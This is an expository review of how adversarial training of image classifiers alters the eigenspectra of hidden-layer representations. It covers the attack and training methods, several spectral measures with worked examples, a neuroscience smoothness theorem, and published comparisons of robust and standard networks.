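# How adversarial training changes the eigenspectra of network representations

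## Adversarial training and the eigenspectrum of a layer

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone alters an image slightly to fool it. At each step, an attack searches for the most damaging small change to each image, and the classifier learns from the altered image. This makes networks much harder to fool, and it also changes the activity of their hidden layers. A layer's eigenspectrum lists the variance of its activity along each of a set of independent directions, from largest to smallest. Several research groups have compared the eigenspectra of adversarially trained and ordinary networks, and they disagree about how adversarial training changes them, partly because different measures of the eigenspectrum can give opposite results on the same data.

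### Adversarial examples

A neural network image classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values, transforms it through a sequence of layers, and outputs one score per class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and it was usually too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled a whole series of them "ostrich".

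Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training images, so their effect is not specific to one training run.

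Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a weighted sum is enough to explain why tiny input changes can fool a network. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average absolute size m. If every input moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so this rise can be large even when ε is too small to see. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so noise has a much weaker effect.

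Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier.

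### Training on the worst case

A one-step attack that needs little compute made it practical to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with equal weight on the loss for clean examples and the loss for these adversarial examples. It misclassified 17.9% of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

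A one-step attack turned out to be too weak a sparring partner. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the permitted change is large, a network trained against the one-step method overfits to the narrow set of perturbations which that method produces, and has no resistance to an attack that takes several steps. They wrote the goal of training as a minimum over a maximum:

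$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by choosing δ while the weights are fixed. The trainer chooses the weights that minimize this loss, averaged over images.

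The perturbation budget ε is defined only relative to a norm, which measures the size of δ. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values per image. A common L-infinity budget for it is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If every value changes by that much, the L2 length of the perturbation is about 1.74. A common L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, but an attacker may concentrate all of that change in a few pixels. Two adversarially trained networks may therefore have trained against quite different perturbations.

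For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which for an L-infinity budget works like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget, which here means clipping any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value.
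4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image as if it were an ordinary training image.

For an L2 budget, the usual version steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation that has grown too long.

To test whether the attack can stand in for the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that no gradient leads to.

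On CIFAR-10, the training attack had a perturbation budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale) and took seven steps of size 2. The wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after standard training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack. Network size mattered a good deal, as small networks that could learn the clean task assigned every image to one class when trained against a strong attack.

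The main variant of the method is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Others it classifies correctly, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a perturbation within the budget can carry them across. TRADES gives each group its own term:

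$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term penalizes the gap between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst perturbed neighbour x′, and it makes no use of the label. (The search for x′ has to begin with a tiny random nudge, because at x itself the gap is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.)

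The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%.

Both objectives measure only the network's final output. Neither includes a term for a hidden layer's activations or their variance, so any change that adversarial training makes to an eigenspectrum is a by-product.

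### How robust the networks are now

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a more effective attack. In April 2026, the top network on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is very large and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A standard network, trained only on unperturbed images, scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The leaderboard's entries for the original method and TRADES had robust accuracies of 44.04% and 53.08%.

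On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is half as big, at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies at this budget for four strong networks, from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for a Swin-L, a large transformer.

These figures are upper bounds. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a network is robust on an image only if no successful perturbation exists, whereas a test can show only that certain attacks failed to find one. The measured figure can be much too high. One RobustBench entry fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under an attack better suited to it. When a paper reports high robustness for a new training method that doesn't use adversarial training,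 it is worth checking which attacks were run.

Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy, which matters for any comparison of spectra. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of standard ones. Where a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the budget. An adversarially trained network and its standard counterpart therefore generally differ in both clean accuracy and robustness, and a difference between their eigenspectra could reflect either.

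### From activations to an eigenspectrum

To obtain the eigenspectrum of a layer, pass N images through the network and write down the layer's activations for each one. If the layer has d units, this gives a table with N rows and d columns. Subtract from each column its average, so that the table records only departures from the layer's typical response, and call the result A. The covariance matrix is then

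$$C = \tfrac{1}{N}A^{\top}A.$$

The covariance matrix has d rows and d columns. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one unit, and each of the other entries measures how much two units vary together.

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and the layer's activity along each one is uncorrelated with its activity along the others. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The eigenvalues are 1.9, for the direction in which both units rise together, and 0.1, for the direction in which one rises while the other falls, so 95% of the variance lies along the first direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on form the eigenspectrum, and their sum is the total variance of the layer.

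A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, so it has one activation per filter per position, and an early layer can easily have several hundred thousand. Researchers can keep all of them or average over positions, and the two options give different spectra. The number of images also limits the spectrum, because N images yield at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) used random sets of 2,816 ImageNet images for each layer.

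Eigenspectra with a thousand values each are hard to compare directly, so most studies reduce each to one number, the **decay exponent** α. It comes from fitting a power law, in which the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n to the power −α. On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −α, so a larger α means that variance falls faster from one direction to the next. Kong and colleagues fitted this line to the 10th through 999th eigenvalues.

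The **participation ratio** is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Salvatore and colleagues describe this measure as the number of significant directions of variance. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. It ranges from 1, when all variance lies along one direction, to d, when every direction has the same variance. Because the denominator squares the eigenvalues, the largest ones dominate it.

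The **effective rank** also counts directions, but with an entropy in place of the squares. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum, so that the resulting fractions p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

This measure also equals k for k equal eigenvalues, but small eigenvalues contribute more to it than to the participation ratio. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide where a network should grow during adversarial training, and credits it to Roy and Vetterli. Some authors compute it from singular values, which for a centred table of activations are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so this version gives a higher count for the same layer.

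The **stable rank** of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the table A, this equals the total variance divided by λ₁. Researchers also apply stable rank to a layer's weights, where it describes the layer's computation rather than its activity on a set of images.

These measures all describe how a layer's activations differ from one image to another, whereas an attack depends on how far the activations move when a single image changes slightly. The **Jacobian** describes this movement. It is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the input pixels, with one row per unit and one column per pixel value. A small perturbation δ changes the activations by approximately the Jacobian times δ. The Jacobian's size can be measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which reflects the average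 effect of perturbations in random directions, or as its largest singular value, which gives the most that a tiny perturbation of fixed L2 length can move the activations. **Smoothness** means that this size is small. A theorem from neuroscience connects smoothness to the decay exponent, but the two are defined separately, so measuring one does not give the value of the other.

The Jacobian also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten makes the Jacobian ten times as large but does not change the decay exponent, the participation ratio, the effective rank or the stable rank. The size of the Jacobian therefore means little except relative to the overall spread of the activations.

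### A worked example

Suppose a layer has 1,000 eigenvalues that follow a power law exactly, with the n-th equal to n^−α. For α = 0.5, the eigenvalues sum to about 61.8 and their squares to about 7.49, so the participation ratio is 61.8² / 7.49, or about 510. The table gives the same calculation for two steeper spectra, along with the other counts. Its last row uses the α = 0.5 spectrum with only the first eigenvalue changed, from 1 to 100.

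| Spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues | Decay exponent, fitted from the 10th to the 999th | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n to the −0.5 | 0.5 | 510 | 787 | 62 |
| n to the −1 | 1 | 34 | 180 | 7.5 |
| n to the −2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| n to the −0.5, first eigenvalue raised to 100 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 24 | 1.6 |

In the top three rows, faster decay goes with fewer directions, however they are counted. From these rows alone, it would be reasonable to treat "faster decay" and "lower-dimensional" as the same finding.

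In the last row, the participation ratio no longer follows the fitted exponent. The ratio drops from 510 to about 2.6, nearly the value for α = 2, although 999 of the 1,000 eigenvalues are unchanged. One direction now holds 62% of the variance, up from less than 2%. The fitted exponent is still 0.5, and even a fit through all 1,000 points would move it only to about 0.53. The effective rank also falls, but only to 24, because the long tail of small eigenvalues still contributes to it.

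The α = 1 spectrum decays twice as fast as the one in the last row, yet its participation ratio is 34 against 2.6, its effective rank 180 against 24 and its stable rank 7.5 against 1.6. If these spectra came from two real networks, a group that correctly fitted exponents would report that the α = 1 network had the more compressed representation, and a group that correctly computed participation ratios would report the opposite.

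Effective rank depends nearly as much on whether it is computed from eigenvalues or singular values. For a layer with an α = 1 spectrum, it is 180 when computed from the eigenvalues and 787 when computed from the singular values, which fall as n to the −0.5.

Kong and colleagues found that eigenspectra decay slightly faster in two adversarially trained networks than in their standard counterparts, and inferred that the robust representations are lower-dimensional. The inference holds if the spectra follow a power law from the first eigenvalue. But their fit starts at the tenth, so it doesn't measure the few large eigenvalues that mostly determine a participation ratio. Their finding about decay may be right, but it doesn't establish that the robust representations are lower-dimensional.

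The raised eigenvalue also shows why one cannot tell from a spectrum alone whether a network is robust. Suppose the layer in the example is the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer, whose activations a linear classifier reads. Stretching the activations tenfold along one direction raises the first eigenvalue from 1 to 100. If the classifier's weights are then shrunk tenfold along the same direction, the network gives exactly the same output as before for every image, perturbed or not. Its robust accuracy is therefore unchanged, although its participation ratio has fallen from 510 to 2.6. Similar rescaling along the other directions could give the layer almost any decay exponent. Training does not make arbitrary changes of this kind, so in practice a spectrum may still carry information about robustness, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

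Two questions remain. The first is whether the eigenspectra of adversarially trained networks differ consistently from those of standard networks with the same architecture, in the same direction across layers and measures. Comparing trained networks can answer this. The second is whether any such change makes the networks robust or only accompanies whatever does. Answering that requires altering the spectrum without adversarial training and then attacking the resulting network.

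## Why faster decay might go with smoothness and robustness

The idea that an eigenspectrum is related to robustness comes from neuroscience. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice looking at 2,800 photographs. They treated the neurons like the units of a layer and computed how response variance falls from one direction to the next. The n-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the decay exponent α was close to 1.

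A brain is harder to measure than a network because a neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. About half of the variance in these recordings was unrelated to the images, according to *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (Morales, di Santo and Muñoz, 2023). Stringer and colleagues therefore showed every image twice. They found the directions of largest variance in the responses to the first showing, then measured how much the two sets of responses varied together along each direction. Noise in one showing is unrelated to noise in the other, so on average only the variance due to the images remains.

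The 1/n decay persisted when the mice saw whitened images, which lack the power-law spectrum of ordinary photographs. This suggests that the cortex wasn't simply passing on the spectrum of the images. Kong and colleagues later found an exponent near 1 in macaque visual cortex too, although from only 166 neurons.

### Why slow decay requires fine wiggles

The exponent did change when the stimuli varied in fewer dimensions, and Stringer and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this. Let f(s) be the response of infinitely many neurons to a stimulus s, and let the stimuli vary in d dimensions. Then

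$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(s)\|^2 < \infty \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\lambda_n}{n^{-(1+2/d)}} \to 0 .$$

If the response has a gradient with finite mean squared size, the eigenvalues must decay faster than n^(-(1 + 2/d)). "Smooth" in this literature usually means only that such a gradient exists, which is a weaker property than having a small Jacobian.

The case d = 1 shows where the condition comes from. Suppose the stimulus is an angle, such as the orientation of a line. Responses along different directions of an eigenspectrum are uncorrelated, and there are only a few uncorrelated slow waves: one sine and one cosine that complete a single cycle, one of each that complete two cycles, and so on. A code that spreads its variance over many directions must therefore include fast waves.

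Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, analysed a code of exactly this kind. Its n-th pair of neurons responds with a cosine and a sine of n cycles, both with amplitude n to the −α/2. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The variance of a wave is proportional to its squared amplitude, so the eigenvalues fall as n to the −α.
2. The slope of a wave is proportional to its amplitude times its number of cycles. The squared slopes of the n-th pair add up to n² times n to the −α, or n to the (2 − α).
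3. The squared gradient of the whole code is the sum of these terms over all n.

For α = 4, the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and they add up to about 1.64 however many neurons there are. For α = 2, every term is 1, so the sum equals the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the responses move 10 units per radian of stimulus. With 10,000 pairs, they move 100 units per radian, although their overall spread hardly changes. The sum stays finite only if α is above 3, which is 1 + 2/d for d = 1.

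With infinitely many neurons, the α = 2 code has no gradient at all. Its responses trace a fractal curve, with new wiggles at every magnification. Two stimuli a small angle δ apart produce responses about √(πδ) apart, so a hundredfold smaller change in the stimulus gives only a tenfold smaller change in the response. The separation still shrinks to zero with δ, so some descriptions of the theorem, in which nearly identical stimuli produce widely separated responses, are too strong for this example.

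Inputs that vary in more dimensions allow more slow waves. In d dimensions, the number of uncorrelated waves with at most k cycles grows as k^d, so the n-th direction needs only about n^(1/d) cycles. The n-th term of the sum becomes n^(2/d − α), and the sum is finite only if α exceeds 1 + 2/d. Photographs vary in many dimensions, so the bound for them is barely above 1.

The table compares the bound with measured exponents. The last column comes from *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, in which Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and then reduced the dimension of the images it received.

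| Dimension of the stimuli | Bound, 1 + 2/d | α in mouse visual cortex | α in the last hidden layer of the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced images | just above 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |

The mouse exponent is above the bound in every row and increases as the bound increases. Slower decay spreads variance over more directions, which lets a population of neurons represent more independent features of an image. Stringer and colleagues therefore interpret an exponent near 1 as a compromise in which the cortex uses as many dimensions as it can while its responses still have a gradient.

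Pospisil and Pillow (2024) challenge that reading in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They showed in simulations that the two-showing method underestimates α because noise tilts the directions along which the method measures variance. They then reanalysed the seven mouse recordings with a method that avoids this bias and found two power laws instead of one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest.

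This is consistent with the theorem, which restricts only the tail of the spectrum and permits a tail exponent of 1.2. But the cortex is no longer at the boundary, so the theory doesn't explain the shape of its spectrum. The number of dimensions again depends on the measure. The participation ratio is 1.68 times higher than for an exact 1/n spectrum, but 357 directions hold 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum.

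### The prediction for robust networks

A code with very steep responses would be vulnerable to tiny perturbations, and Stringer and colleagues suggested that image classifiers might be fragile for this reason. Kong and colleagues predicted from the theory that the layers of robust networks should have larger exponents than those of fragile ones, and closer to 1. They tested this on two adversarially trained networks. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the idea more directly by imposing a 1/n spectrum during training and attacking the trained networks.

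The theorem is that a code with a finite gradient has fast decay. It doesn't follow that faster decay makes a network more robust. That conclusion requires reversing the implication, applying a statement about infinitely many neurons to a finite layer, and assuming that an attacker changes images only in ways that images already vary. The prediction is still attractive because one could check it on clean images, without running an attack.

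Fast eigenspectrum decay does not guarantee a smooth code, although Morales and colleagues present the condition as working in both directions. An eigenspectrum measures how much variance each direction has, but not how quickly the responses along it change with the stimulus. Suppose that in the angle code α is 4, above the bound of 3, but the n-th pair of neurons responds with n² cycles instead of n. The waves are still uncorrelated and have the same variances, so the eigenspectrum is unchanged. But the squared slopes of the n-th pair now add up to n⁴ × n⁻⁴, which is 1 for every n, so summing over all pairs gives an infinite gradient.

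Real networks also show that the condition is not sufficient. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the last hidden layer of eleven standard ImageNet networks and found that the eigenvalues of all eleven decayed faster than the bound. Yet networks of this kind are easy to fool, so their fragility can't be due to eigenvalues that decay too slowly to meet the bound.

A network with ordinary activation functions is continuous, and differentiable except at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. Its Jacobian is finite whatever its spectrum. The bound concerns how the eigenvalues decay as n goes to infinity, but a layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 eigenvalues. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expected every convolutional network to satisfy the theorem trivially.

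Their small network, for example, has a fitted exponent of 1.20 for one-dimensional images, far below the bound of 3. This does not contradict any theorem or make the network's responses fractal, because the fit covers only the 10th to the 316th eigenvalue, and any exponent is possible over a finite range. The same applies to an exponent below 1 in a layer that receives photographs.

Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies to infinitely wide networks, but argue that wide finite networks often behave much like infinite ones. The angle code partly supports this, since at α = 2 its gradient is finite for any number of neurons but grows as neurons are added. So for a finite layer, the useful quantity is the size of the gradient, which the theorem does not specify.

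For photographs, where d is large, the bound also adds very little to the requirement that total variance be finite. If infinitely many eigenvalues follow a power law with α at or below 1, their sum is infinite, so no code with finite total variance can have such a spectrum, whether or not the code is smooth.

### Two counterexamples

The spectrum alone does not determine even the size of the gradient. Two simple changes to a layer increase its sensitivity without changing α.

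The covariance matrix contains only variation that occurs among the images. Nassar and colleagues state the theorem for stimuli on a d-dimensional surface inside a larger space of possible inputs, and the theorem does not restrict what happens when an input leaves that surface. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every image, as many border pixels are in MNIST, and we connect it to a silent unit in a linear layer with a large weight M. The pixel is 0 in every image, so the unit stays silent and the covariance matrix does not change. The decay exponent, the participation ratio and every other measure of the spectrum also stay the same. But if an attacker raises the pixel by ε, the activations move by Mε, which is 10 when M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

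The example also works if the pixel varies slightly. If its standard deviation is 0.0001 and M is 100, the new unit adds only 0.0001 to the layer's total variance, but a perturbation of 0.1 still moves the unit's output by 10. This is possible because a perturbation budget limits the change in pixel values regardless of how much the images vary along the chosen direction.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such sensitivity. If a pixel is always 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is also 0, so the weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Adversarial training changes the pixel, which produces a gradient that can shrink the weights. Part of its benefit could therefore come from changes that do not affect the eigenspectrum of clean images.

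In the other counterexample, multiplying a layer's activations by ten makes the Jacobian ten times as large but leaves α and the participation ratio unchanged. This extra sensitivity is harmless if the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, and measuring the Jacobian relative to the spread of the activations cancels it. The same correction doesn't cancel the increase in sensitivity in the black pixel example, because the spread there stays the same.

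Rescaling also shows that a layer's sensitivity matters only through what later layers do with it. Tatsukawa and Teramae found something similar in the angle code when they added random noise to the stimulus and to each neuron, then calculated how precisely the best possible decoder could recover the angle. With infinitely many neurons, precision stays at the limit set by the noise in the stimulus, even when α falls below 3 and the gradient becomes infinite. This is because the decoder can still rely on the slow waves and ignore the fast ones. In simulations, removing the neurons with the fastest waves hardly affected precision until few neurons were left, while removing those with the slowest waves reduced it early on.

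Another proposed explanation for the exponent in the cortex is energy use. Smaller exponents mean more total activity, which uses more energy, so the code that uses the least energy while keeping full precision is the one at the boundary. This argument assumes random noise, whereas an attacker would choose a more damaging perturbation. Still, if a classifier gives no weight to the fast waves, an attacker gains nothing by disturbing them, so a layer could have slow decay and steep responses without making the network fragile.

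### What survives along the data

For perturbations that turn one plausible image into another, part of the argument does hold. Since slow waves are in limited supply, a given spectrum implies a minimum gradient. The code with the smallest gradient assigns the slowest waves to the directions with the most variance, and its mean squared gradient is then roughly proportional to

$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\,\lambda_n .$$

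Other codes with the same spectrum have larger gradients, as the version with n² cycles does. The spectrum therefore sets a minimum but no maximum for the layer's average sensitivity along the data, relative to its spread, and slower decay raises that minimum. Adversarial training could make a layer much less sensitive without changing α, provided the layer started well above its minimum.

How much α affects the floor depends on d, which nobody has measured precisely for photographs. Nassar and colleagues did not know d even for MNIST and assumed it was large. If the sum above is the floor for a layer of 1,000 directions with a fixed total variance, raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the minimum gradient by about 43% when d = 1 but only about 9% when d = 20. The effect is small when d = 20 because the squared gradient of a unit-variance wave in the thousandth direction is only twice that in the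 first. So the theory gives a reason to expect somewhat faster decay in robust networks, but a weak one for images. If adversarial training reduces a layer's sensitivity severalfold while α rises by a few tenths, the change in α can account for only a small part of the reduction.

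## Spectral decay in the convolutional layers

Kong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that adversarial training speeds up spectral decay. They compared each of their two robust networks with its standard counterpart, layer by layer, and found a small rise in α. This rise is hard to interpret because α also depends on the architecture, the layer, the images and the treatment of spatial position.

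### Two pairs of networks

Both architectures are ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against perturbations with an L2 length of up to 3. The robust ResNet-18 was trained with an L-infinity limit of 0.5/255, meaning that each colour value in a pixel could change by at most that amount. This is an eighth of the usual limit for ImageNet. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.5/255 gives an L2 length of about 0.76, so the perturbations used to train the ResNet-50 were up to four times as long.

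Kong and colleagues measured α in several layers of each network and repeated the measurement on three random sets of ImageNet validation images.

The robust network had the larger exponent α across the layers of both architectures. The paper calls the difference slight and notes that the robust networks' exponents are still "much less than one". Its discussion singles out the shallow and middle convolutional layers as the ones where adversarial training moves α closer to 1.

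The robust networks kept the higher exponent at every image resolution from 40 to 80 pixels. The comparison varied resolution because shrinking an image removes fine detail and makes the spectrum steeper. It used the layer of each network that best predicted activity in V1, the first area of the visual cortex.

The result also held when the fit covered the 1st to the 1,000th eigenvalue instead of the 10th to the 999th, but this is a weak check because the two ranges share 990 eigenvalues. About nine-tenths of the points in either range lie beyond the 99th, so if the fit weights every eigenvalue equally, the exponent mostly describes directions that each carry little variance. A fit to the first hundred eigenvalues could give a different answer. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which fits the 11th to the 200th component in networks for CIFAR-10, warns that slopes can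 be compared only when they are fitted over the same range.

The error bars are too small to see easily in the plots, but they measure only how much α varies between sets of images. They don't show how much retraining from different random weights would change α, because each condition has only one trained network. The layers of one network are not independent, so agreement across many layers is weaker evidence than agreement across many networks. If retraining were equally likely to raise or lower α by chance, two pairs would both show a rise one time in four.

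It is also not known whether α rises steadily with the training budget. Kong and colleagues tested how well networks trained at a range of L2 budgets predicted V1 activity. Prediction improved up to a budget of about 0.5 and then levelled off. They did not report α for these networks, though those values would have been a stronger test than two pairs with very different budgets.

### Why the exponents are so low

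An exponent well below 1 results partly from counting every position in the image separately. Townley and Bonner (2024), in *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex*, computed the spectra of convolutional networks in several ways. The exponent was never below 1 when they compared channels (the outputs of a layer's different filters) or looked at a single position, but it could be much lower when they used all activations at all positions.

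The spectrum of a full convolutional layer can decay more slowly than the spectrum at each position. Suppose a layer has 64 channels and 56 by 56 positions, the channel eigenvalues at each position follow 1/n exactly, and activity at each position is independent of activity at the others. Every eigenvalue then occurs 3,136 times in the full layer's spectrum, once per position. The first 3,136 eigenvalues are equal, so a fit from the 10th to the 999th gives α = 0, although the exponent at every position is 1. In a real network, correlations between neighbouring positions weaken this effect.

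Kong and colleagues must have included spatial position in their measurements of ResNet-18, because its layers have at most 512 channels and a spectrum of channels alone would end long before the 999th eigenvalue. The channel spectra could therefore decay at least as fast as 1/n, despite the low exponents they measured.

The higher α in the robust networks could therefore come from a steeper spectrum across channels, or from stronger correlations between neighbouring positions with the channels unchanged. The second explanation is plausible because the robust networks have fewer units that prefer fine detail, and coarse patterns vary less from one position to the next. Measuring α at a single position in both networks of each pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

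The number of images also affects the exponents. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, point out that a limited set of images often makes the smallest eigenvalues look smaller than they are. The measured decay would then be too fast, and the true exponents may be lower still. This bias should be similar for both members of a pair, so the difference between their exponents is more trustworthy than either exponent alone.

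### Forty networks

Kong and colleagues then compared α with robustness across 40 ImageNet networks. Twenty-six were not trained for robustness and ranged from AlexNet to much deeper DenseNets. The other 14 were trained with standard adversarial training, a variant that reuses gradients to save computation, TRADES, or a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

Each network's exponent came from the single layer that best predicted the V1 recordings. Its robustness score was its average accuracy under attacks in three norms. The attack budgets were very small because larger ones would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy. The L-infinity budget, for example, was 1/1020, a sixteenth of the usual 4/255.

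The correlation between robust accuracy and α was weak (R = 0.362, p = 0.022), with a linear fit on α explaining about 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. The correlation also depended on the regression method used to choose the layer. The first analysis used partial least squares, which compresses a layer's activations into a few combinations before predicting the neurons' responses. When the layer was chosen with ridge regression, which instead penalizes large weights, the correlation fell to 0.159 (p = 0.327), or 2.5% of the variance. The networks and their robustness scores were the same in both analyses.

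The sample of 40 networks was large enough to detect a stronger relationship. In the same networks, robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.772 with how well a network predicted V1 activity, and the correlation was still 0.696 with ridge regression. The p-value of 0.022 probably overstates the evidence for α, because many of the networks are closely related. Several of the robust ones are ResNet-50s trained in different ways.

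Between networks of the same architecture, however, the robust one generally had the higher exponent, whichever regression method was used to choose the layer. These findings are compatible if α already varies widely between architectures. Suppose four standard networks have exponents of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and adversarial training adds 0.05 to each. The exponent rises in every pair, but if the standard networks all have the same robust accuracy and the robust networks all share a higher one, the correlation between robust accuracy and α across the eight networks is only 0.11. The standard network at 1.0 has a larger exponent than three of the four robust networks.

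So α is a poor guide to which of two unrelated networks is more robust. The pairs are better evidence for the effect of adversarial training because the networks in each pair share an architecture, but their clean accuracy can differ, and α may be related to that too. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* that networks with exponents closer to 1 tend to perform better when their features are reused for new tasks. An exponent that moves toward 1 could therefore reflect more general features, whether or not robustness improves.

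Clean accuracy also affects the robustness score. An attack rarely corrects a wrong prediction, so clean accuracy is in practice an upper limit on the score. With attack budgets this small, some of the variation in scores among the 26 standard networks may come from differences in clean accuracy.

### The comparison with visual cortex

Kong and colleagues used macaque recordings to examine whether adversarial training makes a network's spectrum more like a brain's. The recordings came from an earlier study in which two macaques viewed photographs and synthetic images with matching statistics. The decay exponent of the macaque spectrum remained above 1 when Kong and colleagues used only a fraction of the images.

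With 166 neurons there are at most 166 eigenvalues, and the researchers caution that the exponent may not have settled. They also used the same two-showing method as in mice, so the bias that Pospisil and Pillow identified may apply here too. If it does, the true macaque exponent is higher than measured, and the gap between cortex and networks is wider.

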